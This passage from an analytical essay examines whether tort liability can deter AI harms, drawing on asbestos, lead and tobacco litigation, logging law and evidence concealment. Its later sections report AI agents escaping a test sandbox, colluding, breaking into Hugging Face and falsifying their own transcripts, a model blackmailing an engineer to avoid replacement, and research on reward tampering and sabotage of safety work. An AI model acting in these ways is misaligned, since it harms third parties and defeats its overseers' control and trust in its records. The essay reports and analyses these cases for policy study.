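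### Why the pigment makers paid so much less

Lawyers call asbestosis and mesothelioma signature diseases, which Sanders defines as unique or nearly unique to people who have inhaled asbestos. A patient with mesothelioma may not know whose asbestos made him ill, but he rarely has to prove that asbestos did. Smokers with lung cancer have nearly as strong a case on causation, because smoking increases the risk tenfold. Lost intelligence is harder to trace to lead, because schooling, poverty, heredity and many other things also affect intelligence. A blood test can detect lead but cannot show whether it came from paint, petrol, pipes or soil.

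Suppose lead lowers every exposed child's IQ by 4 points. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 16 per cent of unexposed children score below 85, compared with about 23 per cent of exposed children. The relative risk is about 1.5. For scores below 70, the shares are 2.3 and 4.2 per cent, a relative risk of about 1.8. A child who relied only on these figures could not prove that lead had put him below either line, even though it had lowered his IQ by 4 points.

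He could instead sue over the 4 points themselves. His own score would not help him much, since nobody knows what it would have been without the lead. He would have to persuade the jury that lead had affected him about as much as it affects the average child.

The relative-risk threshold explains only part of these outcomes. Cigarette makers paid nothing for decades despite a relative risk of about 10, so a strong statistical link is not enough for plaintiffs to win. The California pigment makers had to pay in a case that did not depend on any child's relative risk. Injured children also had a nearer defendant in their landlords, and most of the pigment makers had left the business long before. But none of the three products led to large numbers of successful private claims without either a signature disease or a very high relative risk, which suggests that causation is much easier to prove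 for a rare or distinctive injury than for a small change in something common.

Asbestos also caused both kinds of injury. Mesothelioma is easy to trace to asbestos, but defendants in lung cancer cases often blame smoking. A company that stopped using asbestos because of mesothelioma claims would also have prevented lung cancers for which it might never have paid. In the earlier example, a developer's single precaution likewise reduced both a traceable failure and a hidden one.

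A manufacturer can change a product without making it much safer. Cigarette companies sold "light" brands that produced less tar in machine tests, but smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply or smoking more.

### What the suits uncovered, and when

Defenders of tort law can point to the internal company documents that these cases uncovered. In 1977 asbestos plaintiffs obtained letters from the 1930s in which company executives discussed keeping coverage of asbestosis out of a trade magazine. Minnesota's suit against the tobacco companies made tens of millions of pages public in 1998. Scientists could establish without the companies' files that these products were dangerous, but the files showed how much the companies had known.

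Lawyers expect something similar with AI. The National Law Review predicts that the main dispute in the coordinated suits against OpenAI will be over the exchange of evidence, as plaintiffs look for safety evaluations and records of known risks. Such records can show that a developer ignored a disposition it had measured, but they will reveal much less about one it never thought to measure.

The case against relying on tort law is that most of the exposure happened before companies were held liable. Smoking among American adults fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to 24 per cent in 1998, almost entirely before the tobacco companies started to pay. The 1978 ban on lead paint came before even the early suits. Asbestos use began to fall in the year of the *Borel* ruling, but the federal government also started regulating workplace safety in the early 1970s, so it is hard to say how much of the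 fall liability caused.

Delay also weakens deterrence. If a company discounts future costs at 7 per cent a year, $100 million of damages payable in 40 years matters to it as much as $6.7 million today. The managers who make the decision will have retired by then, and the company may be bankrupt.

By the time asbestos claimants were being paid, the money often came from companies that had done little to cause the harm. RAND warns that executives have no reason to change their behaviour if they think it has little effect on whether they will have to pay. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asbestos Suits Become More Widespread*, an earlier RAND study concluded that the litigation no longer deterred companies from putting profits ahead of workers' health and was failing the sickest victims.

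The two readings are compatible. In these three cases, lawsuits seem to have been better at exposing misconduct and compensating some of its victims than at preventing the original harm. The lawsuits may also have made other industries more careful, since any chemical company could see what had happened to Johns-Manville. That effect could be large, but it would be very hard to measure.

### Which history AI will follow

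Chatbot suits have started much sooner. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, about 15 months later. If liability arrives within two years, a developer that discounts at 7 per cent a year would still value $100 million of damages at $87 million or more today.

However, the early suits mostly involve deaths and detailed transcripts. A transcript in which a model gives someone a plan for withdrawing from epilepsy medication is evidence of causation rather like a signature disease, because few other things could have produced that plan. If the same model only makes millions of people slightly more confident in bad decisions, the harm is much more like the IQ points lost to lead paint. Sycophancy can cause both kinds of harm, as asbestos caused both mesothelioma and lung cancer.

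Unlike Steven Thomas, a chatbot user usually knows which company's product he used, so risk contribution and the asbestos courts' rules would help him no more than market-share liability would. For mild and widespread harm, the states' tobacco suits are probably a more useful precedent, if courts accept the theory behind them.

Such suits would need an estimate of the harm from someone outside the developer. Selikoff did not need the asbestos companies' cooperation because the union had a list of its members and he could X-ray them. Researchers on smoking could ask patients whether they smoked, and AI researchers could use a similar method. They could ask people admitted to hospital with seizures after stopping their medication whether they had discussed it with a chatbot, and ask similar patients who had not had seizures the same question. This design works well for rare injuries because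 it starts with people who have already suffered them.

A study that asked people about their past chatbot use would get less reliable answers than one that asked about smoking. People know roughly how often they use a chatbot but seldom which version they used, and someone who remembers the advice as his own idea might not mention it. People who ask a chatbot about stopping their tablets may also be more likely to stop regardless of its advice. Hospitals, health insurers and universities could do such a study, but only if someone suspected a link between the chatbot and the injury.

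Developers replace models quickly, which would make a study that starts with users difficult. In the earlier example, the normal rate of injury was 100 per million users a year, and the disposition raised it to 140. If researchers followed 100,000 users of a model that was on sale for three months, they would expect 3.5 injuries instead of 2.5, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. The developer could compare rates across all ten million users, but it would need their medical records as well as its own data.

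Frequent replacement also helps researchers, who can compare injuries before and after a developer changes a model for everyone on one day. They could not do this with a product that people inhaled for thirty years. The comparison works best for injuries that follow quickly. Harm that builds up over several years of conversations would involve many versions, perhaps from several companies, and would be as hard to divide among them as Borel's asbestosis was among manufacturers.

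Comparison groups will become less reliable as more people use AI. Suppose a model raises the injury rate from 100 to 250 per million, a relative risk of 2.5, but half the people in the comparison group use another chatbot that raises the rate by the same amount. The comparison group's rate is then 175, and the measured relative risk is only 1.4. The apparent chance that the model caused a given injury falls from 60 to 30 per cent, which makes a case that plaintiffs should win look too weak. Researchers who knew which chatbot each person had used could correct for this, unless almost everyone used one with the same disposition.

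Better records could solve some of these problems. Thomas could not find out who had made the paint in his childhood homes, and Borel had to recall 33 years of dusty jobs from memory. A chatbot's developer can store every message with its date and the version of the model that wrote it, but users can delete conversations, and the developer decides how much of the rest to keep.

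## Whether logging duties can make AI harms traceable

The families in the chatbot suicide cases could sue because the conversations survived. After Adam Raine died, his father searched his phone and found months of exchanges with ChatGPT, which filled more than 3,000 pages when printed. If Adam had deleted them, OpenAI would ordinarily have erased its copies within 30 days, and his parents would have had little evidence that a chatbot had worsened his existing mental illness.

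Other plaintiffs have had access to fewer chat logs. Stein-Erik Soelberg posted videos of some of his conversations with ChatGPT online before he killed his mother and himself. His mother's estate alleges that OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest.

### What a useful log contains

A log is a record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions, with their times and the model version. Each item helps a plaintiff prove something different.

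| Item | What it helps prove | Example from the epilepsy case |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The defect, and what a safer version would have done | Whether the man used the April version of GPT-4o |
| Standing instructions, filters and settings | Whose choices caused the behaviour | Whether an app maker told the model to be encouraging |
| User's messages | What the user already intended | Whether he had decided to stop his tablets |
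| Model's replies | Exposure to the harmful behaviour | Whether the model praised his plan |
| Tool actions | How an agent caused an injury | Whether an agent cancelled his prescription |
| Times | The order of events, and when the time limit for suing began | Whether he threw the tablets away before the reply |
| Responsible party | Whom to sue | Which firm ran the model |

An expert needs the first three items to repeat a conversation on another version of the model. None of the items proves that the developer was careless, because the evidence of carelessness is in test results, internal warnings and launch decisions, which a log of conversations does not include.

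### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetimes. The records must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works. The act specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Other high-risk systems could probably comply with logs that lack some of the items in the table.

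Under Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A victim may take two years to suspect that an AI system caused the harm. By then the company may have lawfully deleted the logs, and a disclosure order under the revised Product Liability Directive would be of little use.

General-purpose chatbots are not usually high-risk under the act. The hospital agent in Abungu's example might be, either as an emergency triage system or as part of a medical device. If it counted as a triage system, the hospital would also have to tell patients that AI was helping to make decisions about them, so the heart patient's family might learn that software had set his priority. The EU's 2026 Omnibus law delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses the act lists, such as triage, and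 until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. They usually have up to 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule could preserve the version of a model that a plaintiff's expert would need to test. But the duty to report depends on a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so a provider that never suspects its system will not report the incident.

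California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Excessive flattery would almost never qualify. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a victim could not use them to find out what had happened.

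### When the evidence is gone

Under American law, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant records. If a party loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and they cannot be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a federal court to order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The court can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the party, only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

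A developer that routinely deletes conversations after 30 days, before it has any reason to expect a suit, does not break this rule. California also does not let a litigant bring a separate suit against an opponent for destroying evidence. In *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998), a child injured at birth sued a hospital that could not find records of his heartbeat during labour. The California Supreme Court left him to seek penalties within his malpractice case.

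A statute requiring logs would help a victim more if it also specified what happens when logs are missing. In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), a school district had destroyed hiring records that federal regulations required it to keep. A federal appeals court held that the destruction could support an inference against the district even if it had not expected a lawsuit. Since 2015, however, Rule 37(e) has required intent for such an inference about lost electronic records, which include AI logs. A legislature could instead make the developer disprove whatever the missing log would have helped to show.

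### The Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shows how much a victim can learn from its own records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes more than 17,000 recorded events. A malicious dataset made one of the company's machines run the attacker's code, and the attacker then collected passwords and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face later used the attacking agent's own logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

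Hugging Face had a detailed record of the actions and their times, but on 16 July it did not know which model had carried them out. It could not tell whether the attacker had jailbroken a hosted model or used an open-weight one. It had no suspect when it reported the attack to the police.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its internal systems on 19 July, and at first nothing connected this to Hugging Face. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

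OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI and Hugging Face had identified the source by comparing their records. The server name was a clue, but on its own it could have meant that someone had broken into OpenAI first.

OpenAI's records then supplied many of the missing details. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws. They escaped from their test environment through a server that supplied software packages, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

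OpenAI also let outsiders examine the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Two of the three investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They checked how complete the transcripts were by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

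The transcripts also improved the explanation of the agents' motives. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass the test. After reading records of the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

Even these transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it. Some agents had falsified a few entries in their own transcripts, though OpenAI says the logs its graders and monitors receive were unaffected. The investigators also relied on AI agents for most of the reading, and those agents made mistakes. In six days, the work used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free but few plaintiffs could afford.

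### What Hugging Face could have proved alone

Even without OpenAI's records, Hugging Face could have proved an injury, which included at least the cost of repairs, and traced most of the steps that led to it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) notes that the agents reached no customer content except five datasets, which appeared to be connected to the tests.

Identifying the defendant would have been harder. Hugging Face could have sued an unnamed attacker and asked the court to order other companies to disclose who had used their services. But the agents had worked through an account and a cloud application that belonged to other people, so those disclosures would first have identified more victims. The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI.

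Without OpenAI's report, Hugging Face could have proved almost nothing about whether OpenAI had been careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists missed warnings that became public only through that report. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the package server to exchange messages, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of that server. It blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. A jury might call that careless, but OpenAI could reply that the agents escaped the next day through a different, previously unknown flaw.

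OpenAI disclosed all this voluntarily. A company that wanted to avoid a suit could have closed its investigation on 20 July and told nobody. SB 53 might not have required a report, because the attack injured no one and the state would have had to show that the agents' deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, though he might have been less forgiving if he had found out from someone else.

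Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. Intent is probably the obstacle, as with the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Robert Morris deliberately released his program onto the internet, but OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a sealed environment.

### Identifiers for agents

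If the agents had carried identifiers, Hugging Face might have traced them to OpenAI sooner. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose real-time monitoring, activity logs, and identifiers that would show people which agent they are dealing with. An identifier could be linked to the firm responsible for the agent, as a number plate is linked to a car's owner.

By 2026, progress on identifying AI agents was mostly voluntary. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that a website can check where they came from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun work on standards for agent identity, but American law imposes no general duty to use identifiers.

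Signatures work for agents that use the channels their developers intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet through a package server and logged in with other people's credentials, so their requests would not have carried a signature attached by a browser. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies supplying computing power and online tools could help monitor agents that no single developer controls. Records from the code sandbox helped Hugging Face more than an identifier would have.

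### What a complete log cannot show

A log records what a model did, but not what it would have done with safer training or stronger safeguards. The attack happened during a test in which OpenAI had turned off safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI later built a new test and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A separate AI reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

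These results would help Hugging Face argue that the missing safeguards caused the break-in. They do not show that OpenAI was careless to leave the safeguards out, since it was trying to measure what the models could do without them. The results also came from new experiments, which a plaintiff can repeat only if the developer keeps the model. OpenAI moved the research model that did most of the damage into restricted storage, and Wijk and colleagues could not run it. A duty to preserve evidence therefore needs to cover models as well as logs.

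Logs are even less informative about influence. In the earlier example, a faulty chatbot's replies are too warm 55 per cent of the time instead of 50, so a user who receives 300 replies will see about 165 that are too warm instead of 150. The log contains every word, but nobody can pick out the 15 extra replies or say whether they changed his mind. The rest of the log may give a jury some indirect evidence of influence, for example if he wrote "you've convinced me" and reported the next day that he had thrown his tablets away.

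### Privacy and the ChatGPT logs

Keeping records that help one victim also reduces the privacy of many people who have no complaint. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. The newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. The order did not apply to some business customers. OpenAI objected that complying would break its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

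The same kind of order in an injury case would preserve people's messages about illness, sex and family quarrels, because those are the subjects on which a chatbot might do harm. Hackers could steal the messages, and other litigants could ask for them. Some users would stop asking for help if they knew that deleting a conversation did not erase it.

However, much of the useful evidence, including model versions, standing instructions, filters and the dates they changed, contains little or nothing about users. A law could require developers to keep these records for ten years, the normal outer limit for claims under the Product Liability Directive, and let them delete conversations much sooner. Users could download signed copies of their conversations, so that a court could check that nobody had altered them. The man with epilepsy could then rely on both his saved transcript and the model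 that produced it, which OpenAI would still have. This would not help someone who had no reason to save a copy.

### Open-weight models

When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the model's developer usually has no logs. The AI Act's retention duties cover only logs under a company's control. An app maker that runs an open-weight model can keep records, but a criminal who uses one to attack a company will not.

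As Ramakrishnan warned, a developer can gain by choosing the riskier form of release. Suppose attackers would do $50 million of harm with a model that its developer hosts, and $100 million with the same model if anyone could download it. Logs would let victims prove causation for 60 per cent of the harm in the first case, but only 5 per cent in the second. Making the model downloadable would double the harm but reduce what the developer would expect to pay under strict liability from $30 million to $5 million.

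A negligence rule can reverse the ranking. If hosting the model with good safeguards counts as reasonable care and publishing it does not, the developer owes nothing for hosting and $5 million for publishing. But $5 million is a weak deterrent to an extra $50 million of harm, and a modest commercial advantage from publishing would outweigh it. To correct this incentive, lawmakers will probably have to regulate the release itself, because a developer cannot log the use of copies it does not run.

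### Combining many logs

Many logs together can sometimes show that a model probably caused an injury, which a single log often cannot. In the earlier example of ten million users, each of the 1,400 injured users had only a 29 per cent chance of having been hurt by the model. Suppose the logs show that 500 of them had discussed stopping their medication with the chatbot, and that a similar group using the old version had only 120 injuries over the same length of time. The new version would then account for about 380 of the 500 injuries, so each of those 500 users would have about a 76 per cent chance of having been hurt by it.

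| Injured users | Injuries expected with the old version | Injuries with the new version | Chance that the new version caused a given injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed stopping medication | 120 | 500 | 76 per cent |
| Did not discuss it | 880 | 900 | 2 per cent |
| All | 1,000 | 1,400 | 29 per cent |

All 500 users in the first group could now meet the ordinary standard of proof. At $100,000 each, the developer would owe $50 million, instead of nothing, for a disposition that did $40 million of harm. It would overpay because 120 of those users would have been injured anyway, and 20 victims of the disposition in the other group would still lose their cases. Even so, its liability would be much closer to the harm than before.

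The comparison must be limited to people who discussed stopping their medication with one version or the other, because people who raise the subject may be more likely to stop anyway.

Combined records can also reveal a disposition that no single record would. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and test runs and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings without authorisation during one of the training runs that produced the research model. One transcript of an agent probing a server could be a fluke, but a rising rate across many transcripts suggests that training had strengthened the behaviour.

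In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. If a harmful behaviour occurred in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of that size would contain about 200 examples.

A sample of conversations without names can show how often a model misbehaves, but not who was injured afterwards. Identifying the injured requires matching conversations to medical records. A court could appoint a neutral expert to do the matching and give both sides only the totals, which would protect most users' privacy. The expert would need the logs of both injured and uninjured users, and a developer has no general duty to keep those logs for a suit that nobody has brought.

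## Whether liability makes developers fix hidden faults or avoid finding them

The claims that liability under-deters hidden faults, diverts effort from them and rewards concealing them are predictions about how developers behave. Direct evidence from AI companies is scarce, so much of the evidence has to come from other industries.

### Safety research as evidence for plaintiffs

Ramakrishnan warns that a company's own research can give plaintiffs the evidence they lack. Wagner (1997) raised a similar concern about chemicals. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* argues that a manufacturer can generally avoid liability for slow-acting harm by not researching it, because victims and governments are unlikely to do the research. Even an exemplary testing programme does not reliably protect a manufacturer from being sued. Wagner excludes harms that appear immediately and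 signature diseases, which are linked almost exclusively to one substance.

Her main evidence is a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which estimated how many substances had no toxicity information at all.

| Type of substance | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|
| Drugs and their other ingredients | 25 per cent |
| Pesticides and their other ingredients | 38 per cent |
| Food additives | 46 per cent |
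| Cosmetic ingredients | 56 per cent |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds made a year | 78 per cent |
| Other chemicals, less than 1 million pounds made a year | 76 per cent |
| Other chemicals, amount unknown | 82 per cent |

Drugs and pesticides generally had to pass tests before sale, and companies had studied them far more than other chemicals. This suggests that regulation produced research that liability did not.

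The figures support the claim of under-deterrence more than the claim that liability suppressed research. A chemical made in large amounts can injure more people, so companies should have tested it less if they strongly feared creating evidence, or more if they strongly feared causing injuries. The amount produced made almost no difference to how much they tested.

Wagner gives other reasons for the lack of testing. By 1996 a cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million per chemical, competitors could use the results for free, and customers assumed products were safe anyway. She found no earlier attempt to measure how liability rules affect testing for latent harm.

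AI developers have less excuse to skip initial tests because of cost. Running a few thousand test conversations on two versions of a model costs much less than feeding a chemical to rats for two years. Finding out how such conversations affect users is much more like toxicology, and developers are probably more tempted to avoid it.

Wagner would require a manufacturer that had skipped basic tests to disprove causation. Margaret Berger's *Eliminating General Causation*, also published in 1997, went further. It proposed dropping the requirement to prove that a substance can cause the disease, and basing liability on a company's failure to develop and share information about risk. Wagner's *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) built on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", which would use tort suits to produce the missing research. Like Ramakrishnan's penalties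 for failing to investigate, these proposals would make ignorance expensive for companies, but somebody would still have to suspect the product before suing.

### Breach investigations without written reports

Better evidence of concealment comes from companies that have been hacked. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators about what happens after a breach. Companies often have a lawyer run the investigation because they can keep plaintiffs from seeing communications made to obtain legal advice and documents prepared for expected litigation.

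None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

Some of the lawyers said they had changed their practice because of a 2020 ruling in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its data breach. One lawyer said that about three quarters of his investigations had produced written reports before the ruling, and at most a quarter did afterwards. This is only one person's estimate, but it links a change in legal risk to a change in what companies wrote down.

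Several lawyers said they would be less likely to request a report if the company's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely, so the missing reports were not a random selection. One wanted a full report only if the breach had affected nobody, since the company could then learn from it without fear that anyone else would read it. Lawyers also kept investigators' recommendations out of reports, in case the client ignored one and suffered another breach. Investigators complained that without a report, technical staff found it hard to remember what they had been told to fix or to persuade managers to pay for the fixes.

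This supports the claim that liability rewards concealment, since the companies were paying to make a failure harder to prove and may have become less secure as a result. But they investigated because they already knew something had gone wrong, so the study provides little evidence about whether companies avoid looking for problems in the first place. Schwarcz and colleagues also caution that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or exactly what causes it.

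An AI developer would find it harder to use legal privilege to keep routine tests secret. When the health insurer Premera tried to withhold security audits done before its data breach, a court refused because the audits were normal business functions. A developer's pre-launch tests are much like those audits. The developer could still avoid creating evidence by not running the tests.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose giving investigations more legal protection but requiring companies to disclose specific evidence about what happened. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that without such reporting duties, greater liability could lead AI companies to hire lawyers and adopt symbolic safeguards that reduce their legal exposure without making their systems safer.

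### Meta's halted study

American school districts accuse Meta in court filings of stopping research when it disliked the results. According to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025), Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on Project Mercury, a study of the effects of deactivating accounts. People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts allege that Meta then called off further work, although staff privately told its head of global public policy that the conclusions were valid.

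Meta says it stopped the research because the method was flawed. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, describes the work in IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026) as a pilot that found only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. Legal Reader quotes him as saying the pilot was meant to test whether researchers could overcome such expectations, and that they could not.

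This is a reasonable scientific objection, since people know whether they have left Facebook. It better explains why Meta would abandon that design than why it would not try another. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that other documents describe Meta rejecting internal efforts to study teenagers' health. However, The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) noted that the documents behind the November filing were not public and that Meta had asked the court to strike them. Outsiders therefore could not check the quotations against their context.

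Even if the allegations are true, fear of liability may not have been the reason. Meta ran the pilot about two years before the wave of lawsuits over social media and mental health began. According to the filing, Meta dismissed the results internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative", which suggests concern about its reputation. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior data analyst gave a similar reason for secrecy, telling jurors in Tennessee that a famous leak had shown him how people could misinterpret user research. Weakening tort law would not remove that motive.

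Tort law also made the study public. An executive at another company who sees a five-year-old pilot study come out in court might decide to finish and publish such research, or never to start it.

### What plaintiffs' investigators find

Lawsuits can also uncover faults, as the tobacco and asbestos documents showed. *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) examines this in the car industry. *Litigation's Safety Role* (Center for Justice & Democracy, 2019), a summary by a group that campaigns for access to the courts, reports that recalls following litigation were on average four times larger than others and that most involved more dangerous defects. It also reports that some lawsuits uncovered defects whose existence or extent neither manufacturers nor regulators had known.

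The comparison does not prove that lawsuits caused the larger recalls, because lawyers have more reason to sue over a dangerous defect in a popular car. But one recall in the study helps to show how litigation can work. It concerned General Motors' ignition switches, which could slip out of position and cut the engine and airbags. After Brooke Melton died in a crash in 2010, an engineer working for her parents' lawyer compared the switch from her car with a newer one. He found that the design had changed without a change in the part number. General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars over the switches in 2014.

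Experts in the coordinated suits against OpenAI could make a similar discovery by comparing two versions of GPT-4o, a method like the engineer's. Litigation can therefore make a hidden fault traceable. But the Meltons' lawyer had a wrecked car to start from, and an investigator has nothing comparable when a model flatters a user into a quarrel with his brother.

Carmakers also risk being sued when they fix a fault. Morgan Lewis' *Automotive Manufacturers Rising Litigation Risks Fuel Caution* (2025) warns that plaintiffs' lawyers base class actions on recall documents, even after voluntary recalls, and may cite the documents as evidence that the company knew of a defect before selling the car. The law firm advises its clients to coordinate what they write. Federal law limits this caution by requiring carmakers to report safety defects, but AI developers have no equally broad duty.

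### What AI developers have published

AI developers have nevertheless published a good deal about their models' misbehaviour, which is some evidence against the claim that liability leads to concealment. They publish much of this in system cards, which accompany new models and describe how the developer tested them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a test with a fictional scenario in which the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs.

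That disclosure was embarrassing but carried little immediate legal risk, because the engineer was fictional. System cards mostly describe behaviour that has injured nobody. They may increase the developer's legal risk if a similar failure later hurts someone, since a plaintiff could cite them to show that the developer knew about the fault.

OpenAI published its post-mortem on GPT-4o in early May 2025, almost four months before Adam Raine's parents sued. The legal consequences of publishing it became clearer later, when eight attorneys general cited the same episode. The post-mortem is therefore good evidence that OpenAI was candid before such suits, but not of what it would do now.

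In October 2025, after the Raine suit began, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million users, that was over a million people a week. OpenAI presented the figure alongside evidence that a new model responded better. It did not publish an estimate of how often ChatGPT made such people worse, which a plaintiff would need.

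The strongest evidence that liability does not make developers conceal faults is Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed, so it could probably have kept quiet. Chatbot lawsuits were well under way by then, but they concerned a different kind of harm, and the break-ins seem to have done little damage, so Anthropic may have had little liability to fear.

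OpenAI had less choice about disclosing the Hugging Face attack, since the victim already had the name of an OpenAI server. But it also published a technical report and let outsiders read its agents' transcripts, which few of the breach lawyers would have advised. Google confirmed its model's break-ins only after a newspaper had reported them. The three companies made different choices even though all of them could be sued in American courts, which suggests that liability was not the only influence.

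Developers described these kinds of behaviour before any court had awarded damages over them. The record therefore shows that developers will disclose faults when the legal cost is uncertain, but not what they will do after a large verdict that relies on a system card.

### Whether visible and hidden faults share a cause

Diversion matters less if visible and hidden failures share a cause, and work on emergent misalignment by Betley and colleagues suggests they sometimes do. GPT-4o became hostile on unrelated subjects after learning to write insecure code without telling the user. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained another copy on the same kind of code, but in examples where users requested it for a security class. The first copy seems to have learned something general about how to treat people as well as something about code.

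Researchers later found the same pattern with other kinds of bad training. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some of these models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40 per cent of the time. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training an affected model on a few hundred good examples largely restored its behaviour. In Weil's terms, the elasticity of such a repair would be high.

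These results count against the claim that liability diverts effort. But the researchers created the faults with deliberately bad data, and ordinary faults may not have such a simple common cause. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to misbehave only when a message contained a secret trigger, so a developer that tested only ordinary conversations would have found nothing to repair.

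*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing whether fixing a visible fault also fixes a hidden one. The researchers trained a model on tasks where it could gain by cheating, starting with flattering users' political views. When they then gave it a chance to rewrite the code that calculated its own reward, it did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000. Training the model not to flatter users or cheat on the other easy tasks made the tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

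An Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), found a larger gap between visible and hidden behaviour. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research. The researchers had given it information about how to cheat, so the fault was partly artificial. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

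A developer responding to suits over chatbots might well stop working on the fault once the model did well on chat tests. Harms from its AI agents would then remain under-deterred, though no more so than before. How much a lawsuit helps therefore seems to depend on whether the developer changes the training that produced the fault or only trains the model to behave well in the setting where people complained.

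### Training a model that recognises tests

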